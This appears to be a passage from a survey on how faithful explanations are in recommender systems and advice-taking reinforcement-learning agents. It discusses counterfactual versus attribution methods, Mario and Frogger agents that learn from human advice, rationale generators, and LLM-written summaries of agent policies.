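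Counterfactual explanations can also mislead by leaving out the largest influences on a decision. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a system with the score 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ and a threshold of 0.5. If both inputs are 1, the score is 0.55. Lowering x₂ to 0.49 would change the decision, so an explanation might mention only x₂, although x₁ supplies more than four fifths of the score. The same could happen with a film that is barely in the top five. Removing one minor film from the history might displace it, and the explanation would then leave out the larger contributions to its score, which an attribution would include.

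Mothilal and colleagues argue that attribution mostly shows whether an input is enough to produce the decision (sufficiency), while counterfactuals mostly show whether the decision depends on it (necessity). They tested the inputs that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, ranked highest in data on income and credit, and found that many were neither necessary nor sufficient. In a credit dataset with 20 inputs, changing only one of the top three reversed the prediction in fewer than half of the attempts. Changing the other 17 together nearly always reversed it, though changing 17 inputs isn't fairly comparable to changing one. Mothilal and colleagues recommend using both kinds of explanation, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also concludes that each is often incomplete without the other.

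Removal seems the better measure for a customer who asks why a film is on her list, because putting a film on the list is a decision. The poor results of SHAP-guided removal fit this view, although a test that defines success as displacing the film favours methods designed to displace it. Attribution suits someone who wants to know what made up a predicted rating.

Both methods also depend on how an input is removed. The recommender can easily treat a film as unwatched, but every hotel has some level of cleanliness, so researchers have to substitute another value, such as the average. Different substitutes can produce different explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think people who know the field should make this choice.

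### Many small causes in one sentence

A sentence written from perfectly measured influences can still be inaccurate. Suppose a recommended film is 0.50 points ahead of the film in sixth place. Twelve films in the viewer's history each add 0.045 points to this lead, 0.54 in total, and the viewer's other 30 films have no effect on it. Removing all twelve would put the recommended film 0.04 points behind, while removing any eleven would leave it just ahead. The twelve films are therefore a correct counterfactual explanation, and none of them can be left out.

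Four of the twelve films are comedies from the 1990s, and no other description fits as many of them as neatly. A language model writes, "Because you watched comedies from the 1990s." These four films account for only 0.18 of the recommended film's lead, which would still be 0.32 points without them. The explanation leaves out the other eight films that mattered, so its correctness is 4/12, or 0.33. If nine of the 30 films that didn't matter are also 1990s comedies, the explanation wrongly includes them, and its informativeness is 0.33 − 9/30 = 0.03.

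A broader description wouldn't solve the problem. "Films from the 1990s" might match nine of the twelve films and 22 of the other 30, which would raise correctness to 0.75 but leave informativeness at 0.02. A short description can be accurate only if the films that mattered share something the others lack, and a recommender can work well without such a pattern.

FIRE has a similar problem because it reduces more than a hundred inputs to at most five names. If those five inputs raised the chance of a positive opinion by 12 percentage points and dozens of smaller influences raised it by another 18, a sentence that reported all five correctly would still account for less than half of the rise.

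An explanation can make clear how much it leaves out. In the film example, "We picked this because of twelve films you've watched, including four comedies from the 1990s" would be accurate, and the viewer could ask to see the list. It is less appealing than "because you love 1990s comedies", so a system trained to produce explanations that people like would be unlikely to write it.

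## Agents that learn from human advice in words

People explain the game in ordinary English to the Mario agent built by Krening and colleagues, and their advice determines many of its early moves. Unlike the recommenders described so far, the agent doesn't write anything. But because the advice is an input, we can trace it through the calculation and work out when "I jumped because you told me to" would be a faithful reason, if the agent could give one.

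### From a sentence to an object and an action

Someone explaining *Mario Bros.* might say, "Mario should jump on enemies." Another person would understand this, but a reinforcement-learning agent needs an action for every state, and the sentence doesn't specify how close the enemy should be or how fast Mario should be running. Some earlier methods required advisers to give these details in numbers. Krening and colleagues point out that nobody tells a beginner to hold the jump key for ten frames when an enemy is 2.5 blocks away. None of the five people in their experiment mentioned a number.

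Object-focused advice reduces a sentence to an object and an action, such as "enemy, jump right". The agent tries the action wherever it meets that kind of object and learns from experience where it works. The agent keeps a separate table of Q-values, its estimates of future reward, for each kind of object. Each row in the coin table stands for one situation, such as a coin to the northeast of Mario.

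In one case, the advice was to jump quickly to the right when Mario met a Goomba, a common enemy in the game. The agent learned that this worked well when the Goomba was to Mario's right and neither too near nor too far. It also learned that the same jump was a mistake when the Goomba was directly above Mario, because he hit his head on it and was hurt.

### Sorting advice from warnings

People also explain what to avoid. "Jump on enemies" and "Do not walk right into an enemy" both pair an enemy with an action, so the agent needs a way to tell advice from warnings. Krening and colleagues used sentiment analysis to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, then treated positive and neutral sentences as advice and negative ones as warnings.

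Their sentiment program, from Stanford, was trained on film reviews, which are poor training data for a game full of chasms, fireballs and killing. It correctly classified only 56% of the sentences people produced when they explained the game freely, and 50% of those they produced when asked to follow a set pattern. Most of the errors were advice that it classified as warnings. For example, it labelled "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative.

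Krening and colleagues therefore split each negative sentence into clauses and classified each clause separately. If at least half of the clauses were positive or neutral, they counted the sentence as advice. In "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it", the first clause is neutral and the second negative, so the sentence counts as advice. Splitting raised accuracy from 56% to 83% for free-form explanations and from 50% to 86% for structured ones.

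The 86% is lower than the 91% that a program would have scored by labelling every structured sentence as advice, since only 4 of the 44 were warnings. After the splitting, the filter still labelled three structured sentences as warnings, two of them wrongly, so it found at most one of the four real warnings. It did better on the free-form explanations, where all the sentences it still labelled as warnings were warnings. Today's language models would probably make far fewer of these mistakes.

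Some errors arose because many participants gave reasons for their advice, saying things like "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life". The agent did not use the reason, and the mention of losing a life could make the advice look like a warning. Krening and colleagues suggest that a later version could turn such reasons into rewards, so that the agent would learn from this sentence that losing a life is bad.

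### The artificial Q-value

When the agent meets an object in a new situation, it gives each action an artificial Q-value: +2000 if the person advised the action, −2000 if the person warned against it, and 0 otherwise. No reward in the game comes close to 2000, so these numbers outweigh anything the agent has learned. The agent keeps updating its ordinary Q-values from the rewards it receives, without using the artificial ones.

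Once the agent has followed the advice a set number of times in a situation, it removes the artificial value for that situation and relies on what it has learned. If the limit is 25, Mario will follow the advice to jump right 25 times when a coin is to the northeast and another 25 times when a coin is to the southwest, even though jumping right doesn't help in the second case.

With several objects on the screen, the agent adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. In an example from the paper, Mario sees a coin and an enemy. A person has advised him to move right for coins and jump right for enemies, and has warned him not to move left near coins or walk right into enemies. The table shows the starting values and the values after learning:

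| Action | Coin, start | Enemy, start | Total, start | Coin, learned | Enemy, learned | Total, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 | 2000 | 2000 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Walk right | 2000 | −2000 | 0 | 10 | −50 | −40 |
| Move left | −2000 | 0 | −2000 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Mario jumps right both before and after learning, but the other two actions swap ranks. Moving left has the lowest total at the start because someone warned against it. After learning, walking right has the lowest total because an injury carries a much larger penalty than a missed coin. The starting values can't reflect this difference because every warning counts for −2000, however serious the danger is.

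The warning about enemies also contributes to the first choice. Without it, walking right would start with a total of 2000 and tie with jumping right. A complete reason for Mario's first jump would therefore be "you told me to jump right at enemies and not to walk into them".

### What five advisers taught the agent

The five participants played the game and then explained it three times. First they answered an open question about how to play. Next the researchers asked them to complete the pattern "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action". Finally, they filled in a survey that listed the objects, with pictures, and the available actions.

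The learning runs used only the survey answers, which already matched objects to actions. The runs therefore show what an agent can do with a list of such pairs. Krening and colleagues tested the sentiment filter separately, so the runs don't show that an agent can learn a good policy from a spoken explanation.

After 400 rounds of learning, the agent given the best adviser's answers fell into chasms about 16% of the time, compared with 34% for an agent without advice. The researchers identified the best advice from the agents' results, so a typical adviser probably helped less. Chasms were hard for every version of the agent because its description of the game didn't include Mario's speed or whether he was in the air.

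The agent recovered from hostile advice. One of the researchers wrote advice meant to do as much harm as possible, such as telling the agent to stand still while an enemy approaches. This agent soon did as well as the one without advice, and it also ended up falling into chasms 34% of the time. Mediocre advice could be harder to overcome. Hostile advice quickly produces negative Q-values, so almost any other action looks better, whereas mediocre advice earns a small reward, and the agent may take a long time to discover an action that earns more.

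A short earlier paper, *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2016), reported that adding warnings to advice roughly doubled the reward the agent collected from different objects. Some of this gain may come from the agent adding up the values of all the objects on the screen, whereas with only advice it considered each object separately.

The way the researchers asked for advice affected its quality. The set pattern produced more usable sentences than the open question, 27 compared with 19, but nearly all of the 27 advised Mario to jump. Mario cannot reach the goal by only jumping straight up. Krening and colleagues attribute this repetition to the mental effort of remembering the game while fitting each answer to the pattern. The survey took less effort, and its answers were more varied.

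Other explanations are possible, because everyone answered the questions in the same order and only the survey listed the actions. People speaking freely tend to say "jump on" or "get" without a direction, so the list may have helped as much as the lower effort did. Five participants are too few to tell. The survey was certainly better at drawing out advice that people had forgotten to give. Chasms killed Mario more often than anything else, yet nobody gave usable advice about them in answer to the open question. Three people gave some when they followed the pattern, and all five did in the survey.

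### When "because you told me to" is faithful

Suppose we add a program that makes the agent say "because you told me to" whenever Mario does what his adviser recommended. Whether this explanation is faithful depends on how the agent chose the move.

Some moves are random because the agent has to explore. At the start of training, it picks a random action in 80% of its steps, and this share falls over time but never below 15%. Even when a random move matches the advice, the faithful explanation is that the agent picked it at random.

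When the agent isn't exploring and the artificial value is in force, "because you told me to" is a faithful explanation of its action. In the coin-and-enemy example, the value of 2000 for jumping right comes entirely from the person's advice, and the agent may have no experience of enemies.

After the agent removes the artificial value, it chooses using the learned totals of 60, −40 and −1. Mario still jumps right, but now because jumping right has brought reward. The jump looks the same to the adviser, who would probably find the explanation "Because you told me to" as convincing as before, although it would no longer be faithful.

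The advice may still have influenced how the agent learned these Q-values. The best adviser's agent was still avoiding more chasms after 400 rounds, by which time the advice had presumably expired in most of the situations that Mario often meets. A better rationale would be "I first tried this because you told me to, and I kept doing it because it worked". This describes the agent's training as well as its present decision, but it could still be wrong about a particular jump, because the agent might have discovered the jump without help. We could find out by training it again without the advice.

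The sentiment filter can also make errors. If it mistakes "Do not walk right into an enemy" for advice, the agent will walk Mario into enemies until the artificial value expires. The rationale "I walked into the enemy because you advised it" would then be faithful to the agent's calculation but not factually consistent with what the person said.

A template could easily give this agent faithful rationales, without learning from human explanations. The program can check whether a move was random and whether an artificial value was in effect, so the template could choose the right sentence each time.

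### The paper in Lipton's bibliography

Lipton cited this work as an example of an agent with a second model that puts its strategy into words. The citation is almost certainly to this paper, since his bibliography lists the same six authors, title and journal, *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems*, with the date 2016. The paper appeared online in November of that year and in print in March 2017.

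That paper describes a sentiment filter and a learning agent, but no model that produces sentences. Two of its authors, Harrison and Riedl, also worked with Ehsan on an agent that produces rationales, which may explain the confusion.

### Advice written as rules

Two decades earlier, Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, had also built agents that take advice. Their advisers watched the agent and wrote suggestions in a simple programming language. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues reproduce one of these rules in *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*: if an enemy is near and to the west and an obstacle is near and to the north, the agent should move east and then north. The rule is precise about when it applies, unlike the advice from Krening's participants, but the adviser has to learn the programming language.

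Maclin and Shavlik explained in a 1994 version of the work that the program inserts the rules directly into the agent's utility function, which estimates how good each action is. Further training then refines the rules. Advice increased the expected reward no matter when during training people gave it.

This makes a faithful rationale harder to write than it is for the Mario agent. The rule never expires, but after enough training the agent may no longer follow it in its original form. The explanation "Because you told me to" could then become gradually less faithful, with no clear point at which it becomes false.

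Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted people to give a learning agent rules in English. One part of their project translates a sentence into a formal advice language, where each piece of advice specifies a condition and an action. The other part uses the formal advice to train players in simulated robot soccer. According to Krening and colleagues, the agent learns values that cancel out bad advice.

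Advice can contribute to the value an agent gives an action without changing the agent's decision. Suppose that advice adds 2 to the value of passing the ball, experience adds 3, and holding the ball has a value of 4. The agent passes, because passing has a total value of 5. Without the advice it would have held the ball, so "because you told me to" is a good reason. If holding the ball had a value of only 1, the agent would have passed even without the advice, though the advice would still account for two fifths of the value of passing. Attributions and counterfactual explanations can differ in the same way about a recommended film.

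Toro Icarte and colleagues express advice in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what should happen always, eventually or next. In their grid world, an adviser can tell the agent to get to the key and then to the door, or to always avoid the nails. The agent estimates the results of its actions by counting what happened when it tried them. Normally it assumes that any action it has rarely tried will earn the highest possible reward, which leads it to explore. With advice, it assumes this only for those that seem to bring it closest to fulfilling the advice.

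Good advice greatly reduced the training the agent needed, and the method also coped with misleading advice, including hostile instructions such as one to step on every nail. As with the Mario agent, advice influences what the agent tries, and the agent relies on its own experience where it has enough. A faithful rationale for an early move might be "I haven't tried this much, and it seemed the quickest way to the key you mentioned".

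### Advice that doesn't expire

In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) designed an agent that always gives a person's advice priority. They were concerned that a teacher may feel ignored and powerless if the agent follows advice at first but later does whatever earns the most reward.

The agent treats advice like a push. If the person says "right", it moves right for a set number of steps, until "friction" ends the push, and then chooses for itself again. It stores the advice for each state it passes through. Whenever it returns to one of these states, it follows the stored advice regardless of its learned values, unless the person has replaced it with new advice.

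Krening and Feigh tested this agent in a game in which it must find an injured person and take him to an exit near a radiation leak. They first used simulated teachers. Two instructions, "down" and "right", were enough for the agent to take the shortest route, which passes next to the radiation. It finished in 10 steps with a reward of 102. Given four instructions, it took a safer route and finished in 12 steps with a reward of 100.

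An agent that chose actions only by reward would eventually prefer the shorter route. When this agent takes the longer one, its learned values can't explain the choice. The faithful explanation is "because you told me to", even on the hundredth attempt.

An explanation that cites the person's advice is less true of individual steps. The person says "right" once, and with low friction the agent follows it for five squares. In some simulations, the simulated teacher gave advice at random moments, and the agent stored instructions that made it walk into walls repeatedly. "You told me to go right here" would be false at the wall, because the teacher had given the instruction several squares earlier. A human teacher would probably notice the problem and correct it.

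Krening and Feigh then had 24 people train both this agent and one that learns from praise and criticism. The participants found the agent that took advice less frustrating and more intelligent, and thought the way it used their input was clearer. It got these ratings without explaining anything, apparently because it followed advice immediately. But the participants' sense that the agent was clear doesn't prove that they understood it. They could also use only four words with this agent, "up", "down", "left" and "right", so the study shows little about how agents handle ordinary language.

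### Descriptions that guide exploration

Advice about one game level may not fit the next. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, tried to make advice carry over to new levels of *Frogger*, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road. They trained a neural network to take a description of a move, such as "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me", and reconstruct the squares around the frog and the move it made.

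On a new level, the program searches its training sentences for the one that best describes making some possible move in the present situation. It uses this sentence to give each action a probability, Prₗ(a), and combines it with the probability based on the agent's Q-values, Pr_q(a):

Pr(a) = Pr_q(a) Prₗ(a) / Σₐ′ Pr_q(a′) Prₗ(a′)

For example, suppose there are two possible moves. The Q-values give a probability of 0.3 for moving up and 0.7 for moving left, while the sentence gives 0.8 and 0.2. The products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the agent moves up with a probability of 0.24/0.38, or 63%. As training continues, the program gradually evens out the probabilities from the sentences. Once both are 0.5, the agent moves up 30% of the time, the same as with the Q-values alone.

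This program could display its selected sentence as the reason for a move. Early in training, the sentence influences the choice, which makes it a better candidate for a faithful rationale than text written afterwards. The rationale would still be incomplete, because the Q-values also affect the choice and in this example favour the other move. Late in training, the program could select the same sentence in the same situation even though the sentence had almost no influence on the move.

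The agents that used language learned faster than both an ordinary Q-learning agent and an agent that had the same examples of moves without the sentences. Harrison and colleagues conclude that language adds useful knowledge that the examples don't provide.

Other results make this less certain. The sentences came from a grammar based on things people had said, and the researchers deliberately introduced errors by sometimes choosing a grammar rule at random. An agent trained with random rules 40% of the time did better on two of the three levels than one trained with them 20% of the time, at least when moves always worked as intended. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the extra errors kept the network from fitting its training data too closely. But the main advantage may have been the network itself, which could generalise from the example moves. A fairer comparison would include an agent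 with a similar network trained without sentences.

Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, replaced the artificial sentences with people's own words. They used 1,935 examples in which people had explained why an action should be taken in *Frogger*. One network learned to write advice for whatever is on the screen. Another network receives both this advice and the screen and scores the possible actions. The agent then combines the advice scores with scores from its own experience:

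α × advice scores + (1 − α) × experience scores

The weight α starts high and falls to zero after about 6,000 of the 10,500 training episodes. When the game gave frequent rewards, this agent learned a good policy thousands of episodes before one without advice. When the game rewarded only reaching the goal and penalized only dying, the agent without advice learned to stay where it was. Examples from people helped, but the agent without advice had none in any form, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the words.

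The generated advice resembles a rationale, and because the agent produces it before moving, it can affect the move. However, the scoring network also receives the screen as input and could make good choices while ignoring the advice. Researchers could test this by giving the network advice written for a different screen and checking whether its scores change. This test is unnecessary after α reaches zero, because the advice then can't be the reason for any move, even if it matches every one.

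### Comments about what a person wants

People sometimes comment on an agent's behaviour without telling it what to do. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner prefers it to recharge in the living room. The owner might say "Great job", "You should have gone to the living room" or "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen". Their agent infers what the person values from such comments, then chooses its own actions. Krening and colleagues suggested a similar approach, turning people's reasons into rewards.

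The method assumes that every feature of the agent's behaviour has a weight, which is positive if the person likes the feature and negative if not. The program gives each comment a sentiment score ζ and works out which features f the comment is about. It then looks for weights w that satisfy

ζ ≈ f · w.

"Great job" refers to whatever the agent has just done. "Top left would have been better" refers to the objects in that corner, and "The light-blue squares are high valued" names a feature directly.

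The program starts with a weight of 0 for each feature, with a variance of 25. The comment about blue squares has a sentiment score of 13, and the program allows for an error with a variance of 0.5. The new weight is 13 × 25/(25 + 0.5), or about 12.7, so a single clear comment almost completely determines it.

Sumers and colleagues tested the idea in a game where a learner collects coloured shapes and only the teacher can see how much each is worth. They began with 104 pairs of people. About 63% of rounds included praise or criticism, 34% included descriptions of good or bad features, and only 6% included statements about what the learner should have done, so a system that accepts only commands would have missed most of this teaching.

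Another 148 people then taught one of three programs. The table shows the average score as a percentage of the highest possible score:

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the human games | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8 |
| Human learners | 44.3 |

The literal program uses only the sentiment that people express. The pragmatic program is also built on the assumption that people mention things for a reason. If a teacher just says "pink circles", it counts pink circles as good and lowers the weights of features that the teacher doesn't mention. It performed almost as well as the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

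If the literal program goes for the blue squares, "because you said they were valuable" is a more faithful reason than "because you told me to", which would usually be wrong for these programs. The pragmatic program can also have a reason that nobody stated. If it avoids yellow circles because the teacher never mentioned them, its explanation should include that, so that the teacher can correct a wrong guess. The choice also depends partly on chance, since the program draws its weights at random from the range it estimates to be likely and then makes the best choice for those weights.

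### Coaching that the final agent never receives

In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues use advice only during training. Their agent first learns to follow a coach on simple tasks, where it is rewarded for doing what the coach advises. The advice can be a direction, a point to head for or a short instruction such as "Open the blue door". Abstract advice is hard to learn to follow by trial and error, so a coach can guide the agent step by step with simpler advice, and the agent then learns to produce the same actions from the abstract advice alone.

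Next, the coach guides the agent through a new, harder task. A separate policy learns to imitate the agent's actions on this task but doesn't receive the advice. This policy then performs the task without a coach.

Once the Mario agent's advice has expired, "because it worked" is a fair summary of why it chooses an action, since its Q-values reflect the rewards it received. The final policy here, by contrast, has learned only to imitate, and it doesn't compare expected rewards when it chooses an action. Its most faithful short rationale might be "because that's what I did in situations like this when you were coaching me".

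Coaching can greatly reduce the supervision an agent needs. In a set of simple mazes, the best form of advice required about an eighth as much supervision as expert demonstrations, and less than a twentieth as much as rewards at every step. These figures include the supervision used to teach the agent to follow advice. But they count one reward and one piece of advice as equal amounts of supervision, which Watkins and colleagues admit is unrealistic. In two mazes for a four-legged robot, an agent trained on rewards alone eventually became nearly perfect, while the coached agent stopped improving earlier.

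Most of the coaches in these experiments were programs. A small test in a grid world with doors and keys used human coaches, all researchers at Berkeley. Thirty minutes of their coaching produced slightly worse results than 30 minutes of demonstrations, with only three runs of each.

Watkins and colleagues also describe a problem that affects any rationale based on advice. During training, a coach will often say "open the door" when there is a door in front of the agent, so the agent may learn to open any door it sees without learning what the instruction means. It would then appear to obey, and the explanation "because you told me to" would be convincing but false. The coach could test for this by placing the agent in front of a door and telling it to do something else.

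## Agents that describe their actions as a human would

Krening's Mario agent used human sentences to choose its moves. In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues used human sentences to train a program that comments on an agent's moves in *Frogger*. The sentences came from people who explained their moves aloud as they played. For each of the agent's moves, the program writes what a person would probably have said after making it. Ehsan and colleagues called this "rationalization".

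### From twelve players to a grammar

Twelve people on three continents recorded themselves playing a version of *Frogger* in which the frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs. They put the recordings through a transcription service and matched their own remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs of actions and explanations.

A player can explain the same move in many ways, so a program's sentence can be perfectly good without matching what one player happened to say. To have something to score against, Ehsan and colleagues turned the 225 pairs into a grammar. Each rule covers a certain kind of situation and can produce sentences that suit it. For example, a rule for moving up into a gap between cars might produce "There's a gap, so I'm going forward". Which rule applies depends on the triple

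(s₁, a, s₂),

where s₁ is the frog's position and the layout of the board before the move, a is the move, and s₂ is the position and layout afterwards.

The program is an encoder-decoder network, which researchers mainly use to translate between languages. The encoder reads the triple as a string of symbols, as it might read a sentence in French. A decoder like NRT's then writes an English sentence, and at each word it can give more weight to some parts of the input than to others.

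The grammar supplied sentences for every possible triple on a map. Ehsan and colleagues set aside a fifth of each rule's examples for testing and copied the rest until every rule had 1,000 training examples. They blanked out 30% of the board's rows in these training examples, which makes the examples harder for the network to memorise.

To score one of the network's sentences, they found the most similar sentence that the grammar could produce, using the overlap measure BLEU. They then checked whether the rule behind it was the rule that had produced the test sentence. Accuracy is the share of sentences for which it was. The table compares the network with a program that always uses the commonest rule and one that picks any of the grammar's sentences at random:

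| Share of the map filled with cars and logs | Network | Commonest rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 0.78 means that the network usually made the kind of remark the researchers' rules prescribed for that board and move, so it clearly learned most of the grammar. But the test didn't involve an agent. The grammar has a remark for every possible move in every position, including moves no trained agent would make, and the network would have scored the same whichever agent it later commented on.

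The scores may also be slightly too high. Ehsan and colleagues discarded sentences with a BLEU score below 0.7, so that badly worded ones wouldn't match a rule by accident, but they don't say whether they counted the discarded sentences as errors. Each set of test examples also came from the same map as its training examples, so we can't tell how well the network would do on a new map.

### Real speech and two fields of view

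Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, dropped the grammar and trained a similar network on what players said. They collected spoken explanations of over 2,000 moves from 60 people. The game paused for ten seconds after each move and turned on the player's microphone, so each remark was linked to a specific move. Players could correct the automatic transcript immediately, and at the end they could review all their moves in a replay.

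The network receives the board as a string of symbols, along with the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. Ehsan and colleagues built a "focused-view" version, which receives only a window of 7×7 squares around the frog, and a "complete-view" version, which receives the whole board. They replaced a random 20% of the squares with a dummy value when training the complete-view version, to make it generalise better. The two versions therefore differ in both field of view and training method, and we can't be sure which difference accounts for the results.

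For the same move to the right, the focused-view version wrote "I had cars to the left and in front of me" and added that it needed to avoid them. The complete-view version wrote "I moved right to be more centered", which would leave more time to react to a car from either side.

Both sound like a person playing the game, and the second sounds like a person who plans to be in the centre, which a Q-learning agent doesn't do. The second sentence would still be roughly faithful if the agent's Q-value for moving right is high because central positions led to fewer collisions, but the Q-value may be high for some other reason.

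The complete-view generator has a more definite problem, because it can mention things that an agent with a limited window can't see. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a Q-learning agent could learn to play *Frogger* well with such a window, so they gave the focused-view generator the same one. The complete-view generator might write that the frog moved left because a log outside the agent's window wouldn't arrive in time. That could be true of the board, but it couldn't be the agent's reason. People still preferred the complete-view rationales when Ehsan and colleagues asked them to compare the two.

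In two of the published complete-view examples, "logs" appears as "laws", presumably because the speech-recognition software misheard the players and the network learned to reproduce the errors.

### The case for rationales that needn't be faithful

Like Lipton, Ehsan and colleagues observe that people's explanations may not match how they decided. We still accept such explanations as giving some insight into the other person's thinking, and Ehsan and colleagues think a program's explanations could be useful in a similar way.

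Ehsan and colleagues give three main reasons for using rationales. Non-experts can easily understand them. Rationales may also create rapport and make people more confident in a system and more willing to use it. Finally, they can be generated fast enough for a person and a machine to work together in real time, because the generator gives up some accuracy for speed. Where people need a deeper or more accurate explanation, the researchers suggest adding other methods. By 2019 they had replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the old term can suggest making excuses.

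Accessibility is a good argument for having agents describe their actions as a human would. A newcomer learns more from "I had cars to the left" than from a pair of Q-values, and the sentence may help them notice a car they had missed.

The argument from speed is weaker, at least for *Frogger*. A Q-learning agent has already looked up its Q-values by the time it moves, so displaying them takes no longer than running a second network. Finding out what the Q-values depend on takes extra work, but for an agent with a table of Q-values, that could just mean looking up the same position without the car.

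Rapport is a benefit only if the system deserves the confidence that rapport creates. The 2017 paper begins with a person who works alongside a search-and-rescue robot. When the robot fails, this person wants to know why so they can train it further or report a bug to the manufacturer. A rationale generator is poorly suited to this because it describes what a sensible person might have been thinking if they had made the same move, while the robot may have made it because of a flaw in its training. Adding a deeper method would help, but a fluent rationale gives the person little reason to ask for it.

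### Two frogs with the same explanation

The 2017 generator works out its sentence from the board and the move:

sentence = g(s₁, a, s₂)

The 2019 generator has slightly different inputs, but neither version receives the agent's Q-values. If two agents make the same move in the same position with the same result, they get the same sentence, even if they moved for different reasons.

Imagine two frogs, each with cars to the left and in front. The first frog's training penalised collisions and rewarded progress towards the top of the board. The second frog's developer made a mistake and rewarded it mainly for being near the right-hand edge, with no penalty for collisions. These are their Q-values, with the cars and without them:

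| | Up, with cars | Right, with cars | Up, no cars | Right, no cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frog | −40 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Second frog | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

Both frogs move right when the cars are there, and the generator explains both moves with "I had cars to the left and in front of me". The explanation describes the board correctly in both cases, but it is faithful only for the first frog, because that frog would have moved up if the road had been clear, while the second would have moved right anyway.

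When the road is clear, the second frog moves right again, and the generator might write that the frog wanted to be more centred. The generator can give a plausible reason for each move, so a developer who reads the explanations could easily miss the mistake in the reward. They would probably notice the frog drifting to the right if they ignored the explanations and watched it.

Giving the generator the Q-values wouldn't solve this by itself. The players' remarks didn't depend on any agent's Q-values, so a network trained to imitate those remarks could ignore the Q-values and imitate them just as well. In the 2019 user studies, the moves came from human players, so there were no Q-values for the sentences to misrepresent.

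It is also harder to generate explanations for moves that people wouldn't make. Ehsan and colleagues point out that reinforcement-learning agents don't learn to play *Frogger* as humans do. A generator trained on human play will have few examples of an agent's strangest moves, which are the ones people would most want explained. Unlike the messages of agents that write before they act, these explanations don't affect what the agent does, so a bad explanation doesn't make the agent play worse.

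### Summaries of an agent's behaviour

General-purpose language models can now generate comments on an agent's actions without recordings of human players. The information they receive limits what those comments can reveal about the agent's reasons.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used GPT-4-turbo to summarise an agent's policy as a whole instead of explaining single moves. The agents acted in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with features such as locked doors, lava and moving obstacles. A rule-based program described in words everything an agent saw and did over 50 episodes, and GPT-4-turbo wrote its summary from this text and the running total of the agent's reward.

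One agent could see only the 3×3 squares around it. According to its summary, it followed a "right-wall method", going forward until it met an obstacle and then turning. Another agent chose its actions at random, and its summary described unstructured behaviour, such as repeatedly opening and closing doors and dropping keys without using them. This is encouraging, because the language model could have invented a strategy, whereas the *Frogger* generator would have given a human reason for every random move.

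Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked the summaries of the other six agents. Each student watched two-minute videos of some of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the language model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the language model's points. Partial matches counted as half.

All the students who assessed the point that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles" rejected it. The point describes how the agent processes information, which a video doesn't show. The students could judge whether a summary fitted the agent's behaviour, so their scores mainly measure factual consistency.

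In a separate study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to a video of selected moments from the agent's play. However, Admoni and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the text and the video helped people pick the right agent from three clips. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were more confident in their choice, but not significantly more accurate.

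Some participants also thought the text explained why the agent acted as it did. One wrote that it had helped them identify "many strategies and code that the agent is using". The language model had no access to the agent's code, and apart from the rewards it had little information that a patient viewer couldn't have seen.

### A test with agents that act alike

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could tell apart agents that make the same move for different reasons. They used a simulated building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers wrote the agents' policies themselves, so they knew the true reason for every move. Under the Rescue policy, agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under Search, they explore every room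 first. Under Fixed, they follow a set route and ignore everything else.

Their method first builds a decision tree that copies the agent. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is rubble in a certain room, that ends in an action. The program trains the tree on the agent's actions, lets both the agent and the tree act in the building, and adds the situations they meet to the training data, with the agent's choices as the correct answers. The tree therefore learns what the agent would do even in situations that arise only from the tree's own mistakes. Saulières lists 34 works that copy an agent's policy into a more readable form, and half of them use decision trees.

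To explain a move, the program follows the tree's questions from the top down to the action. It puts this decision path into words and gives it to GPT-4, which writes the explanation. If an engineer walks east and the questions on the path are mostly about unexplored rooms, the engineer is probably searching, but if they are mostly about rubble, the engineer is probably trying to clear some.

Zhang and colleagues looked for ambiguous situations, in which the agent's present move fits both searching and rescuing but its next move would differ. They compared explanations based on the decision path with explanations based on a sample of the agent's states and actions, and with explanations that had neither. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy, in per cent. The first two rows cover ambiguous situations, with 20 cases each:

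| Agent's policy | Decision path | Sample of behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Search | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | 80 | 5 | 0 |

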